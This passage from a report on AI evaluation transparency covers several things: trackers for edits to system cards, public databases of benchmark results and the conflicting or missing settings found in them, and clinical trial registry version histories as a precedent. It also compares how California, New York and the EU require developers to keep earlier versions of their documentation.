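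The page for GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) lists 11 changes between July 9 and August 20, all to links or the title. Seven have the same dates as changes to the GPT-5 page, perhaps because the website updates its recommendations on many pages at once.

A useful tracker would follow the links on the introductory page, record where each one leads, and save the card, the PDF and any data files. Anthropic put the revised Sonnet 4.6 card at a new address, so software that checked only the old file would have found no change.

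The tracker should ignore menus and recommended articles and save each table entry with its model, test and metric. An alert could then give the old and new values of any score that changed. Saving the images would show when a developer removed or replaced a chart.

Comparing the detected edits with the developer's own change log would also help. OpenAI's log for the Astra card seems to omit a sentence added to the summary, and a tracker that had saved the original could confirm this. Launch announcements should be tracked too, because they often contain test scores but have no log. One check a day could miss changes that last a few hours, so the tracker should check pages much more often during the first few days after a release.

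### Databases of individual results

Archives and trackers preserve documents, but someone studying a trend usually wants individual scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of evaluation results by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. By May 4, 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

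Each record covers one test run. It states the model, the source of the result and whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. It can also include the settings, the uncertainty and whether a higher or lower score is better. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out, and it is marked as missing rather than given a default value. An optional second file contains the prompts, the model's responses and the score for each response.

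Nobody can edit a record once the project accepts it, so contributors have to correct or retract mistakes openly, and the original remains. If someone had entered Astra's first HealthBench scores before OpenAI overwrote them, those scores would still be available.

The project also keeps conflicting results. Evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, on the knowledge test MMLU, because they ran the test with different software. Batzner and colleagues keep both scores as valid records and show the conflict in the accompanying information. A database that kept only the newest score would hide the conflict, and one that averaged the two would report a score that no test had produced.

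The same approach would suit OpenAI's changing baselines, such as the two different scores it reported for gpt-5-thinking on personal data in autumn 2025. With separate records, readers would see such a discrepancy immediately, but not its cause.

Missing information of this kind is normal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined records from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of benchmarks and models, covering about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric examined. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

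Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so for most scores, the absence of a conflict means only that nobody else has published a result. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from legitimate choices of settings, but they are a good reason not to treat a single published score as final.

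The same model may also appear under different names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Reuel and colleagues use software to connect such variants, which makes scattered results easier to find. But "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated snapshot and the other two labels may not, so a study of changes over time has to preserve the original labels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even an exact name match would not distinguish the July version from the August one.

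Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, avoids some of these problems by running the tests itself. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that the group stores the prompt, response and score for every question, and that visitors can inspect them. Epoch's internal system also links each run to the exact version of the code used. At the time, the public code could differ slightly from that version, but Epoch planned to release the exact links.

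Epoch tests both old and new models, so its results are more consistent than scores collected from different companies. If a result looks odd, a researcher can read the responses and check whether the model or the grader made a mistake. In the 2025 announcement, Epoch promised frequent updates but did not commit to keeping superseded runs, so a researcher who relies on a particular result should download the data.

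Neither database can recreate a company's private tests. Epoch cannot run a test without access to it. *Every Eval Ever* can store a score from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, but repeating the test would require the prompts, the grader and the right snapshot of the model.

Developers could release much more without revealing the prompts. They could give each prompt a permanent number and publish whether each model passed it. Readers could then see which prompts a developer had added or removed between cards, compare two models on the prompts given to both, and run paired significance tests, which published averages don't allow.

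### Version histories in clinical trial registries

Medicine has long had a similar problem. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. If they could change it unnoticed after seeing the data, they could choose whichever outcome made the treatment look best.

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US government, lets researchers update a trial's entry while keeping earlier versions available to readers. The registry documents any changes to the primary outcome after registration, as Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014) note in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. *Outcome reporting bias in randomized-controlled trials investigating antipsychotic drugs* (2017) compared the first and last versions of trial entries to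 find added or deleted outcomes.

Some changes are visible only in old versions. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) examined 292 trials from German university medical centers. In 120 of them, the primary outcome in the published article differed from the one in the latest registry entry. In another 41, the article matched the latest entry, but the registry history showed that the outcome had changed after the trial began. Someone who checked only the latest entries would have missed about a quarter of the 161 trials with a change. Most of the changes in those 41 trials were minor, but 13 trials had major ones.

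Researchers still changed outcomes in more than half of the trials, but the histories let other people find and count the changes. Preserving every version of a system card would similarly show which scores, tests and warnings had changed since publication. It would not reveal tests that the developer ran and never reported, because a system card, unlike a trial entry, is written after the developer has tested the model.

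The registry also lets researchers write entries without giving them control of the archive. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, control both their cards and the logs of changes to them. A shared registry for AI documentation could let each company correct its cards while someone else kept the old versions.

### What the law requires

Current laws do not create such a registry. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the transparency section of SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's *General Business Law Section 1421*, part of the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will meet their documentation duties under the EU's AI Act. The table also includes the RAISE Act as New York (2025) originally enacted it, because that version had stronger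 rules on keeping records.

| Rules | When a developer needs a new document | Duty to keep old versions | Public access to old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | When it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | None for published reports; five years for information it redacted | No duty to provide it |
| New York, current RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | No duty to provide it |
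| New York, original RAISE Act | When it materially changes its safety protocol | Dated protocol revisions and test records, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | No duty to provide it |
| EU code, Transparency chapter | When relevant information changes, including for updated versions of a model | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Voluntary |

#### California

California requires a transparency report at or before release, and a system card can serve as that report. This section of the law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change is large enough to require a new report. Two companies could therefore make similar updates and reach different conclusions.

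The required content is much narrower than a typical system card. All frontier developers must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The section does not require scores on hallucinations, sycophancy or emotional reliance, so a developer could drop any of those tests from its next card without breaking this rule.

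The deadline depends on the release of a model, and editing an existing report does not trigger a new deadline. But if a large developer materially changes its safety framework, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The same rule for system cards would have required developers to explain important edits, though not necessarily to keep the old text.

When a developer redacts part of a required document, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not require the developer to keep a superseded report online or store every version of it, and it does not give the public access to the redacted material.

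California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could discourage a company from quietly replacing an accurate warning with a misleading one. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and proving that a company changed its wording would require a copy of the original.

#### New York

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions. They also had to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", where reasonably possible, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

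If detailed enough, these records should have shown whether a developer had changed a grader or removed easy prompts, which an archive of public cards cannot show. The public would not have seen these records, however. The law gave the state attorney general access to the safety protocol on request but had no similar rule for the records of individual tests.

A bill in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new article drops the requirement to keep replicable test records, and its trigger for a new report and five-year rule for redacted information use almost the same words as California's law.

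Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That description fits public disclosure better than record-keeping. The original act required developers to publish a safety protocol, but not a report on each model. The amended act requires them to publish those reports, including summaries of catastrophic-risk results, but no longer requires them to keep the private records that would have made the tests easier to check later.

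New York defines catastrophic risk as covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Most of the everyday safety scores in system cards fall outside this definition, so such a report can leave them out. The amended act creates an office to implement the law and has a section on rulemaking, so the state might still add more detailed requirements.

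#### The European Union

The EU's Transparency chapter has the clearest rule on old versions. Signatories agree to update a model's documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release an updated version of the same model, and to keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. They also agree to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", which would cover an accidental overwrite but not a deliberate edit.

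This documentation is mainly for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. The EU's AI Office can request the parts it needs, and those companies receive the current information intended for them. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation. A developer could therefore keep a complete history for ten years while the public saw only the latest page.

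Regulators might not automatically see the history either. Under the code, signatories are to give the AI Office the requested information "in its most up-to-date form". The office can also ask for additional information it needs for its work, which might include earlier versions. But someone there would first have to realize that a change mattered.

The ten-year rule also might not cover the test results in a system card. The Transparency chapter deals with general documentation for all providers. It leaves the additional documentation for models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which deals with risk assessments and safety frameworks.

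The Transparency chapter allows for something like an addendum. If another company modifies a model enough to become the provider of the new version, it has to document only its own changes. Anyone who wants the full history therefore needs records from both companies, and the code gives the public no right to see either set.
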